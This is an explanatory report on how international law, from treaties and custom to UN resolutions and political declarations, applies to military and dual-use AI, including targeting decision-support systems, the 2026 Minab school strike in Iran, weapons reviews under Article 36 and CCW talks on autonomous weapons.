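# International Security Rules for Military and Dual-Use AI

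## What makes an international rule on AI binding?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to choosing targets. Much of the underlying technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful uses and uses in weapons or attacks. For example, a model that helps a laboratory design a drug may also help someone design a poison. As of early December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with military AI. States rely instead on older treaties about war and weapons of mass destruction, unwritten customary law, one binding Security Council resolution from 2004, and a growing number of United Nations resolutions and voluntary declarations that do mention AI.

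These texts differ greatly in legal weight, which is hard to judge from their wording. A binding rule is one that a state has a legal duty to follow. A political commitment is a public promise between states that creates no legal duty, even if many ministers endorse it. Almost all the binding rules in this field predate modern AI, while the international texts about military AI are so far recommendations and political commitments.

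Lawyers usually start classifying rules with Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945), the founding text of the United Nations' principal court. It directs judges to apply treaties, custom and general principles of law, and to use earlier judgments and the writings of leading scholars as aids in finding those rules. The article does not list the Security Council or the General Assembly, but the Council can still bind states because the UN Charter, itself a treaty, gives it that power.

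### Treaties

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The 2024 Pact for the Future is a General Assembly resolution despite its name, and a text titled "declaration" could be a treaty if its signatories meant to take on legal duties.

A state becomes a party to a treaty by consenting to it, normally through ratification, a formal act that follows signature, or through accession if it joins later. Signature alone usually does not make a state a party, though a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. States outside the treaty have no obligations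 under it. Parties may also have different duties, because a state can often join with a reservation that excludes or alters particular provisions for itself. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, allows more variation because its substantive rules are in separate protocols and each party chooses which to accept. A new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) would bind only the states that opted into it.

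Old treaties can apply to new technology through interpretation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a treaty's words to be given their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Lawyers can therefore argue about whether the 1972 ban on biological weapons covers a piece of software, even though its negotiators had no such software in mind.

The law of state responsibility governs what follows from a breach. Its standard statement is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by a UN commission of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only "took note" of them, but the International Court of Justice treated them as reflecting custom in many respects in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when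 an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches an obligation in force for it at the time. The state must then stop the wrongful conduct, keep performing the duty it broke, and make full reparation for any injury by restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or offering satisfaction, such as a formal apology. Only reparation requires damage, so a state that built a banned weapon would be in breach even if it never fired it.

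Getting a ruling is harder, because only states can be parties to cases before the Court, and it has jurisdiction only where they have consented by a special agreement, a treaty clause or a standing declaration. Even a clear breach may therefore never come before a judge. The injured state can still take countermeasures, which means suspending some duty of its own toward the wrongdoer, in proportion to the injury.

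### Customary law

Customary law is unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require separate proof of the practice and of its acceptance as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but there is no minimum period. States must also follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation (*opinio juris*), not merely from habit or convenience. Practice includes military conduct on the ground, legislation, diplomatic letters and conduct around UN resolutions. Silence can be evidence of acceptance if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

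The conduct of companies does not count as practice in forming customary international law. If every AI developer refused to build targeting models, that would be an industry norm, and customary law could begin to form only once states adopted it.

Custom binds all states, including those that refused to join a treaty on the same subject. The exception is a persistent objector, a state that clearly opposes a rule while it is forming and tells other states so. The rule does not bind that state for as long as it keeps objecting. The Commission left open whether this exception applies to peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

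This matters for military AI because much of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, exists as both treaty and custom. Every state is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Some important states, including the United States, are not parties to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which regulates the conduct of hostilities in more detail, but many of its core rules bind them as custom. Breaching a customary rule has the same consequences as breaching a treaty. Some duties are owed to the international community as a whole. If a state breaches one of these, any other state may demand that it stop, but only an injured state may claim reparation for itself.

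### Security Council decisions

Members of the United Nations agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then recommend a response or decide on one, including economic sanctions and, if those are inadequate, armed force. A binding decision needs nine of the fifteen members' votes and the concurrence of the five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, any of which can veto it. (An abstention does not, in practice, count as a veto.)

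A Security Council decision binds all UN member states without ratification, including those that voted against it or had no seat on the Council. The Council can therefore make universal law faster than any other body when its members agree. Only some parts of a resolution are binding, and lawyers identify them by looking for "decides" rather than softer verbs such as "encourages". A state that disobeys is responsible under the ordinary rules of international law and may also face sanctions, though a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

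Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, is the binding Security Council decision that bears on dual-use AI. The Council has discussed AI itself but made no binding decision on it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists formal meetings in 2023 and 2024 and an open debate in September 2025, which South Korea convened without seeking a decision.

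### Resolutions, meeting outcomes and declarations

The General Assembly, where each UN member has one vote, may discuss and make recommendations on almost anything, including the principles that govern disarmament. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, but they do not bind any state, even those that vote for them. The Assembly can also commission reports and convene meetings, and much of the UN's work on military AI has started that way. Under the Commission's conclusions, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, though it may be evidence of one or help one develop.

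Parties to a weapons treaty meet regularly and often decide by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no party formally objects. According to the Court's climate opinion, texts adopted at treaty meetings can have legal effect in two ways, though they are not treaties themselves. The treaty may make the meeting's decisions binding, as the Paris Agreement does for certain information that parties must provide. Otherwise, a decision may count as a later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means, which interpreters must take into account, but only if it expresses real agreement on interpretation. The principle that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, one of the guiding principles CCW parties endorsed in 2019, plausibly meets this condition, while a promise to keep discussing the weapons would not.

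Political declarations have the least legal force. Governments draft them at summits or circulate them for signature, usually with verbs such as "should" and "intend to" to keep them from becoming treaties. A declaration applies only to the states that endorse it, and any of them can withdraw without legal consequence, though doing so harms its reputation and perhaps annoys its allies. Declarations can still matter legally, because the Commission lists public statements on behalf of states among the evidence of *opinio juris*. A government's statement that a practice is already legally required is stronger evidence of this kind than a statement that it is good policy.

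### When a company's act counts as the state's

All of these instruments address states, but private companies build most advanced AI. The law connects the two first through attribution, the legal step of treating conduct as the state's own. An army is an organ of the state, so if soldiers use a commercial model to pick a target, the strike is the state's act, no matter who wrote the software or whether the soldiers disobeyed orders.

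A company's own conduct counts as the state's in narrower circumstances. This happens when the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, such as guarding prisoners, and the company is acting in that role. It also happens when the company is in fact following the state's instructions or working under its direction or control, or when the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

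International courts have differed on how much control is enough. In its commentary on the Articles, the International Law Commission (2001) discusses the Court's judgment on the *contras*, the armed group that the United States backed against Nicaragua in the 1980s. The Court held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but attributed the group's acts to it only where it had directed or taken part in particular ones. General dependence and support were not enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control", in a case about individual guilt and the classification of an armed conflict. Under either test, a defence contract would probably not turn a developer's ordinary business decisions into acts of the state, even if the developer needed the contract to stay in business. If the state instructed the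 developer to run a particular cyber operation, however, that operation would be an act of the state.

A state is also responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for the helping state. This rule could apply to a state that supplies a targeting system to a government that uses it to attack civilians.

### Due diligence

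Even when private conduct cannot be attributed to a state, the state may be at fault for failing to act. Due diligence is its duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by private actors under its control. In the classic example, a host state is responsible for failing to protect an embassy from private persons who storm it, even though it is not responsible for their actions. In the climate opinion, the Court applied the same reasoning to industry, finding that a state that neglects to regulate private emitters is responsible for its own omission and that the question of attributing the emitters' conduct "does not arise".

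Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state that uses the means reasonably available to it has complied even if the harm occurs. What is reasonable depends on the state's capabilities, the available scientific information and the gravity of the risk. The state must also pass laws and enforce them with some vigilance. The duty affects companies only indirectly. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that the court's climate opinion creates no direct obligations for businesses but affirms states' duty to regulate them.

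Suppose a firm publishes its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a terrorist group abroad runs the model to plan an attack. The attack is not an act of the firm's home state. That state's responsibility depends on whether it had a duty to control such releases and neglected it. The climate opinion helps only by analogy. The Court found a stringent standard partly because it regarded the risk to the climate as indisputably established, and a government could reply that the risks of a given AI model are not. The legal basis for a duty is firmer where a binding text spells it out, as Resolution 1540 does for weapons of mass destruction.

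### Where states negotiate

In New York, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, considers draft resolutions and sends them to the full Assembly. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Assembly first considered military AI as a subject in its 2024 session; until then, groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. The Assembly adopts resolutions by majority vote, and in December 2025 it adopted its third on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, over the opposition of Israel, Russia and the United States.

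Any one of those three could have blocked the text in Geneva. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 and works by consensus. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned developing, making and holding biological weapons since 1975, also meet in Geneva and in practice decide by consensus. When a forum is blocked, states can negotiate elsewhere, as they did when they concluded the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the UN.

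Summits outside the UN produce only political texts. The Netherlands and South Korea started the main series on military AI, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which first met in 2023. Some states told the UN Secretary-General, for his 2025 report on military AI, that such initiatives are useful but risk fragmenting the debate.

The UN also divides its work on AI, with what Bruun and colleagues describe as "a clear separation" between military and civilian AI. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed, without a vote, on the terms of a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The military work is divided too. The Assembly's resolutions on military AI deal with areas other than autonomous weapons, which have their own resolutions and the GGE. This arrangement suits missiles better than general-purpose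 models, because a company can sell one model to both hospitals and an air force, and no single UN process covers both sales.

### The main instruments

The table runs from the binding texts to the non-binding ones.

| Instrument | Year | Legal status | Binds | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions | 1949 | Treaties, largely also custom | All states | Protection of war victims |
| Additional Protocol I | 1977 | Treaty, many rules also custom | Parties; all states for customary rules | Conduct of hostilities |
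| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 (in force 1975) | Treaty | Parties | Ban on biological weapons |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1980 | Treaty with optional protocols | 128 parties, per protocol accepted | Particular conventional weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 (in force 1997) | Treaty | Parties | Ban on chemical weapons |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Chapter VII decision | All UN members | Non-state access to weapons of mass destruction |
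| Articles on State Responsibility | 2001 | Expert text, in many respects custom | All states, where custom | Attribution and breach |
| CCW guiding principles | 2019 | Consensus outcome | No state directly; may guide interpretation | Autonomous weapons |
| General Assembly resolutions 78/241, 79/62, 80/57 | 2023–2025 | Recommendations | No state | Autonomous weapons |
| General Assembly resolutions 79/239, 80/58 | 2024, 2025 | Recommendations | No state | Other military AI |
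| General Assembly resolution 79/325 | 2025 | Sets up UN bodies | No state | Civilian AI |
| REAIM summit texts | From 2023 | Political commitments | No state | Responsible military AI |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 2023 | Political commitment | No state | Military AI practice |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Political commitment | No state | Safety of advanced AI |
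| Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems | 2025 | Political commitment | No state | Human control of weapons |

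## What does the law of war already require of military AI?

International humanitarian law applies to every use of AI in an armed conflict, although it does not mention AI. It regulates attacks and the people who plan, approve and carry them out, whatever tools they use. A commander who chooses a target from a ranked list on a screen has the same duties as one who chooses it from a paper map. Articles 48 to 57 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977) contain the most detailed statement of those duties, and Article 36 adds a separate duty to check new weapons before using them.

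### The rules on attacks

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks that has become a clinic is therefore no longer a military objective, even if a database still lists it as a barracks. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

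An attack is indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if the attacker does not aim it at a specific military objective or uses a weapon too imprecise to aim at one. Whether an attack breaks this rule depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines a soldier firing into dense woodland. She probably breaks the rule if she fires blindly because she hears rustling, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from those trees.

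Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about whether the person is one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, homes and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for the presumption to apply.

The rule of proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the commander could reasonably have expected before the attack, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach.

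Article 57 sets out the precautions that put these principles into practice. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacks they expect to be disproportionate. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. States generally read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

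### Which of these rules are customary

The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Protocol, so its rules bind them only where they are also customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds that the rules on the conduct of hostilities are also customary law, in both civil wars and wars between states. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as legal duties.

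The United States has been less willing to accept the presumption of civilian status. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts that the 2015 edition of the US military's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained this presumption. The 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A footnote quoted by the Lieber Institute warns readers not to misunderstand the new wording. An Army legal textbook quoted by Lawfare, a US site on law and security, took the position that US forces have no legal duty to presume that a building or other object is civilian.

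This difference matters for AI. Under the Protocol, remaining doubt counts in favour of the civilian, whereas the US presumption gives way once the available information, which can include a computer's alert, points to a military objective. How much weight an alert deserves depends on how often the computer is wrong, and the manual leaves that judgement to the commander's good faith.

### Decision-support systems and the war in Iran

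A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action while a person formally decides. Buchan describes three that Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel marks buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Human officers make the final choice in each case. The duties in Article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the people who use such software remain responsible for verification.

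The main American system is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Within Maven, Anthropic's language model Claude ranks the targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Military Times also cites Defense Department data suggesting that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time.

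The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that at ten times what was possible before. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. It is harder to establish how much Maven shaped each decision. In March, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (Chatham House, 2026) warned that the details of its use were unclear. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that a human always makes the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*).

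On the first day of the war, a US missile destroyed an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren; UN and Iranian officials have given higher figures. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

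The Pentagon has not published its full inquiry into the Minab school strike. In September 2026, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarised Bloomberg's account of the findings, which include outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials told Albergotti (2026) that they blamed the people who compile target lists. Albergotti adds that AI might have caught the error by comparing satellite images or simply searching the internet.

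Legal commentators mostly see a failure of precaution, whatever part the software played. The Protocol's presumption about schools did little to help because it applies only when there is doubt, and the database gave planners no reason to doubt. The duty to verify applies even without doubt. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, argues that striking a fixed site in an area open to observation, without current and verified intelligence, violates Article 57 by itself. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* similarly argues that, because such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, it would itself be a breach if planners fed Maven outdated data without using those functions.

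An article on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog goes further and argues that the duty to verify a target includes checking the accuracy and reliability of the AI system that proposed it. This seems right, at least where the system's output is a main reason for the attack, because planners who do not know the system's error rate cannot know how much verification its output still needs.

Speed also matters to the legal question. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI lets faulty intelligence lead to strikes quickly, with fewer chances to catch the errors. According to The Decoder, US doctrine does not require target vetting, a separate check of the underlying intelligence, and it is unclear whether the military did it before the strike. What planners can do also depends on the military's earlier choices. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers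 and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. A state that gets rid of its checkers has a weak argument that checking was not feasible.

### A worked example

Suppose an army scans 100,000 people in a city, of whom 1,000 are combatants. Its software flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It therefore flags 900 combatants and 990 civilians, so 52% of the people it flags are civilians. The manufacturer could still truthfully call the system 98.9% accurate, because it sorted 98,910 of the 100,000 people correctly.

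The list is poor because civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among civilians produces more names than a high success rate among combatants. The same software, with the same error rates, does much better or worse as the mix of people changes:

| Combatants among 100,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
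| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

For 95% of the flags to be correct in the original city, the software could wrongly flag only about 47 civilians, or one in 2,100.

The principle of distinction forbids the commander from treating this list as a target list. Striking everyone on it would mean attacking civilians and combatants without distinguishing between them, and a calculation would show the commander this in advance. The commander can lawfully use the list as leads for further investigation.

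Under the presumption of civilian status, a flagged person counts as a civilian until other evidence settles the question. A 48% chance of being a combatant leaves doubt on any reasonable reading of the Protocol. The US wording should lead to the same result here, since a flag that is wrong more often than right hardly indicates that the person is a military objective.

The duty to take precautions requires the commander to have the names checked, preferably against evidence the software has not used. If the software relied on phone records, an analyst who looks at the same records may repeat its mistake. Suppose analysts confirm every real combatant and catch nine-tenths of the errors. The remaining list has 999 names, 99 of them civilians. If the analysts defer to the software and catch only half the errors, 495 civilians remain, more than a third of the list.

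At half an hour per name, checking the whole list would take 945 hours, or about forty analysts working for 24 hours without a break. If the army has fewer people, it should normally strike fewer targets, because Article 57 sets no minimum pace of attack. Much less checking is feasible, however, when a flagged person is about to launch a rocket.

Proportionality becomes relevant only after verification. The rule concerns bystanders near a lawful target, so the commander may not treat the 990 wrongly flagged people as collateral damage to be weighed against military advantage. For each confirmed combatant, the commander must estimate who else a strike would kill and compare that with the military advantage of killing the combatant. Remaining uncertainty also counts, because if one confirmed name in ten is still wrong, each strike has a one-in-ten chance of bringing no advantage.

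The place of attack can increase the expected harm to civilians. Buchan writes that using Where's Daddy? to track people to their homes creates a clear risk of collateral damage, and of excessive damage when the target is of low rank. He would require commanders using the system to carefully estimate civilian harm before each attack, and to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive weapon.

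### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 requires parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies in peacetime and begins when a state starts to study the item. A review may end in a ban, an approval, or an approval with conditions.

It is uncertain whether customary international law requires such reviews. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a customary duty. The ICRC thinks a duty to review also follows from the Geneva Conventions, whose parties promise to respect the law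 of war and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees, but thinks this duty only requires states to check a weapon against the law of war before it reaches the battlefield, while Article 36 also covers earlier stages and all other international law that binds the state.

Reviewers must first determine whether Article 36 covers the system. A decision-support system is usually not a weapon, but it may be a "means of warfare", which lawyers define as equipment with a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. Buchan concludes that Lavender and Gospel meet this test even though people make the final decisions, but that software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 Army regulation limits a weapon system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Under that definition, Maven would probably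 not need a US weapons review.

If Article 36 applies, reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the item. If none does, they apply the general rules, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They judge the item's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. For targeting software, the hard question is usually whether soldiers can use it as intended and still follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

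To answer that question for the system in the example, reviewers would need separate error rates for combatants and civilians, measured on people and in places like those where the army plans to use it. They would ask where the training data came from and which groups it leaves out. They would also test whether an enemy could deceive the system, for example by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military vehicle. Tests with real operators under time pressure would show whether people catch the system's errors.

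A state that buys the system must review its legality itself, because Article 36 does not let it rely on the vendor's word or another state's review. Lawyers cannot do the review alone and may need engineers from the company that built the system, but even those engineers may be unable to explain why a neural network gives the answers it does. Good test results are then a weak basis for predicting how the system will behave somewhere new, because they show that it has worked so far but not why. Buchan suggests that reviewers set strict conditions, such as limiting a system to defensive use, stable environments or direct human control, and refuse approval if conditions are not enough.

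He gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that identifies combatants accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. Its reviewers could give commanders a checklist that limits its use to those conditions. Reviewers of the scanning software might allow its use only to produce leads and require independent confirmation of every name.

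A weapon's legal review can go out of date when the weapon or the law changes. Buchan argues that a modified weapon counts as "new" when the change is material. Adapting defensive cyber software to pursue an enemy on its own networks would need a fresh review, while making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. The United Kingdom says that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives. New treaties or customary rules can also prompt another review, since they may make a previously approved weapon unlawful.

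Major changes to software are hard to distinguish from minor ones. Retraining a model can alter its error rates without changing anything the operator sees. Some systems keep learning after deployment and may behave in ways no test covered. Performance can also change without an update. If the scanning software were moved from an area where one person in ten is a combatant to one where one in a thousand is, the share of its flags that are correct would fall from 91% to 8%. The enemy also adapts. In a submission UNODA gathered for the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, the ICRC warned that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, so a model may need to be re-evaluated or retrained.

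Buchan rejects the idea that Article 36 requires continuous review. His test of material change can work for AI only if the state keeps measuring how the system performs in the field. Otherwise, nobody will know that a change was material until after mistakes occur.

### Command responsibility

Commanders are responsible for their own orders. Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, whose core is also customary law, make them responsible for failing to act against breaches by their subordinates too. A commander is liable if he knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

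Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so command responsibility covers the crimes of the people who operate it. Suppose an audit tells a commander that his analysts approve flagged names within seconds and that many of the people killed were civilians. If he changes nothing, the audit is the kind of information that makes him liable for later unlawful strikes. A commander who never received an audit is harder to convict, which gives armies a perverse incentive not to commission one. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to make sure their forces know their legal duties. In a unit that relies on a targeting system, this should plausibly include knowing the system's limits.

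Many AI-related failures will not be crimes. The war crime of attacking civilians normally requires some form of intent, and Lawfare reports that US officials have described the Minab strike as a mistake and denied that the United States would deliberately target a school. Courts and scholars disagree about whether recklessness is enough, for example when a commander ignores a known error rate. But a state that fails to take feasible precautions breaches the law and owes reparation, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

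### Human rights law outside armed conflict

Most of the law of war applies only in armed conflict, though some duties, such as Article 36, also bind in peacetime. Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs the use of force, and it is much stricter. Officers may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. If the city in the example were at peace and the 1,000 people belonged to a criminal gang, even the 900 correct flags would give no right to kill anyone. Lethal force against any of them would be lawful only if that person posed an imminent threat to life.

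The scan would also need a legal basis, because collecting data on 100,000 people interferes with their privacy. The European Court of Human Rights applies an eight-part test to mass surveillance by states under its jurisdiction.

Human rights law still applies in war, but states and scholars disagree about how it fits with the law of war. According to Buchan, it is unsettled whether the right to privacy protects people abroad, whether combatants have it during armed conflict, and when the conduct of hostilities justifies limiting it. Article 36 reviewers must address these questions because their review covers all the law that binds the state. They might require commanders to limit the scope and duration of surveillance. Surveillance software built for the police needs this review as soon as the state decides that it has a military use.

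### Does existing law suffice?

In its submission for the Secretary-General's report, Russia argues that there are no convincing grounds for new restrictions on AI-based weapons or for adapting the law of war to them. It rejects "meaningful human control" as having no legal bearing, but accepts that humans must control such systems and says each state should choose how. It says that responsibility lies with the official who gives the system its task and orders its use. Russia also argues that AI can make fewer errors than human operators because it is not affected by fatigue or emotion.

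The United States also holds that existing law is adequate. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The US Department of Defense said of its 2023 manual that the law of war does not stop commanders from acting quickly on good-faith assessments of the available information. Lyngaas notes, however, that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where armies may use AI in the targeting process.

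Both governments also resist deriving new limits from the Martens Clause. Where no treaty covers people's case, the clause keeps them under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Buchan agrees that state practice does not make the clause a separate test for weapons, and treats it as a guide to interpreting other rules.

The ICRC starts from existing law too, but doubts that armies can reliably comply with it when they use AI. AI works best with clear goals and representative data, while war involves uncertainty and deliberate deception. The ICRC is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Stress makes this tendency worse. An officer may then formally approve an attack without assessing whether it is lawful. The ICRC also argues that some weapons are so opaque that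 users cannot predict their effects at all, which makes them indiscriminate by nature.

For that reason the ICRC wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons, which the next section covers. It has been more cautious about decision-support systems, issuing recommendations on human judgement, testing, legal reviews, training and after-action reviews, and saying that states could add legal instruments where necessary. AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, complained in its own submission that intergovernmental talks concentrate on the weapon at the end of the targeting process and neglect the software that shapes earlier decisions.

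So far, there is little evidence from actual wars that AI reduces civilian harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that early US military AI did so in Somalia. Newer systems may perform differently, and the ICRC accepts that careful use of AI could help armies protect civilians, for example by gathering information about where civilians are.

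The Minab strike offers support to both sides of the debate over new rules. Existing law already required planners to verify the target, and better use of software might have helped them do so. But the law sets no maximum error rate for a targeting system and no minimum time for a human check, so a commander under pressure can approve a thousand targets in a day without clearly breaking the law on any one of them. Opponents of new rules can reply that a fixed number would fit few situations. Thirty minutes of review is too long when a missile launcher is about to fire, and may be too short for a building whose file nobody has updated in years.

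## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons?

States agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and the parties to the CCW have given themselves until 2028 to write an instrument about them. They have not agreed on whether that instrument will be binding or which weapons it should ban.

An officer using Maven sees a proposed target before the strike. The operator of an autonomous weapon launches it with a description of what to attack, and the weapon uses its sensors to find a match. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will hit, or when or where. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI, and a drone whose pilot approves every shot is not autonomous.

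### From guiding principles to a rolling text

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over the work in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The central principles are that international humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted by Bruun and colleagues). Another is that the right form of human involvement depends on the circumstances. The rest cover matters such as legal reviews, keeping the weapons from terrorists, and not treating machines as if they were human. The principles do not settle how much human involvement the law requires, so no government had to change its plans to accept them.

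The group then failed to agree on a report for the Sixth Review Conference, the meeting that CCW parties hold about every five years, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021). But in May 2023, Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) reports, the group concluded that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations.

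By then many states favoured a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that no army could use in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL) and restrict all others. Using weapons in the first group is already illegal, so the main effect of the prohibition would be to specify which weapons these are, and states disagree about that.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly. In a working paper for the group's last session, ICRC (2026) also recommended that the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank always meets that test, but a house with a sniper inside is a lawful target only because of its present use, and a sensor may not detect that the sniper has left. The ban on targeting people and the limit on objects both go beyond existing law, which lets armies attack combatants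 and, while the sniper is there, the house.

In November 2023 CCW parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. The wording suited governments with opposite aims, because supporters of a treaty could regard the elements as a first draft and opponents could regard them as a description of existing law.

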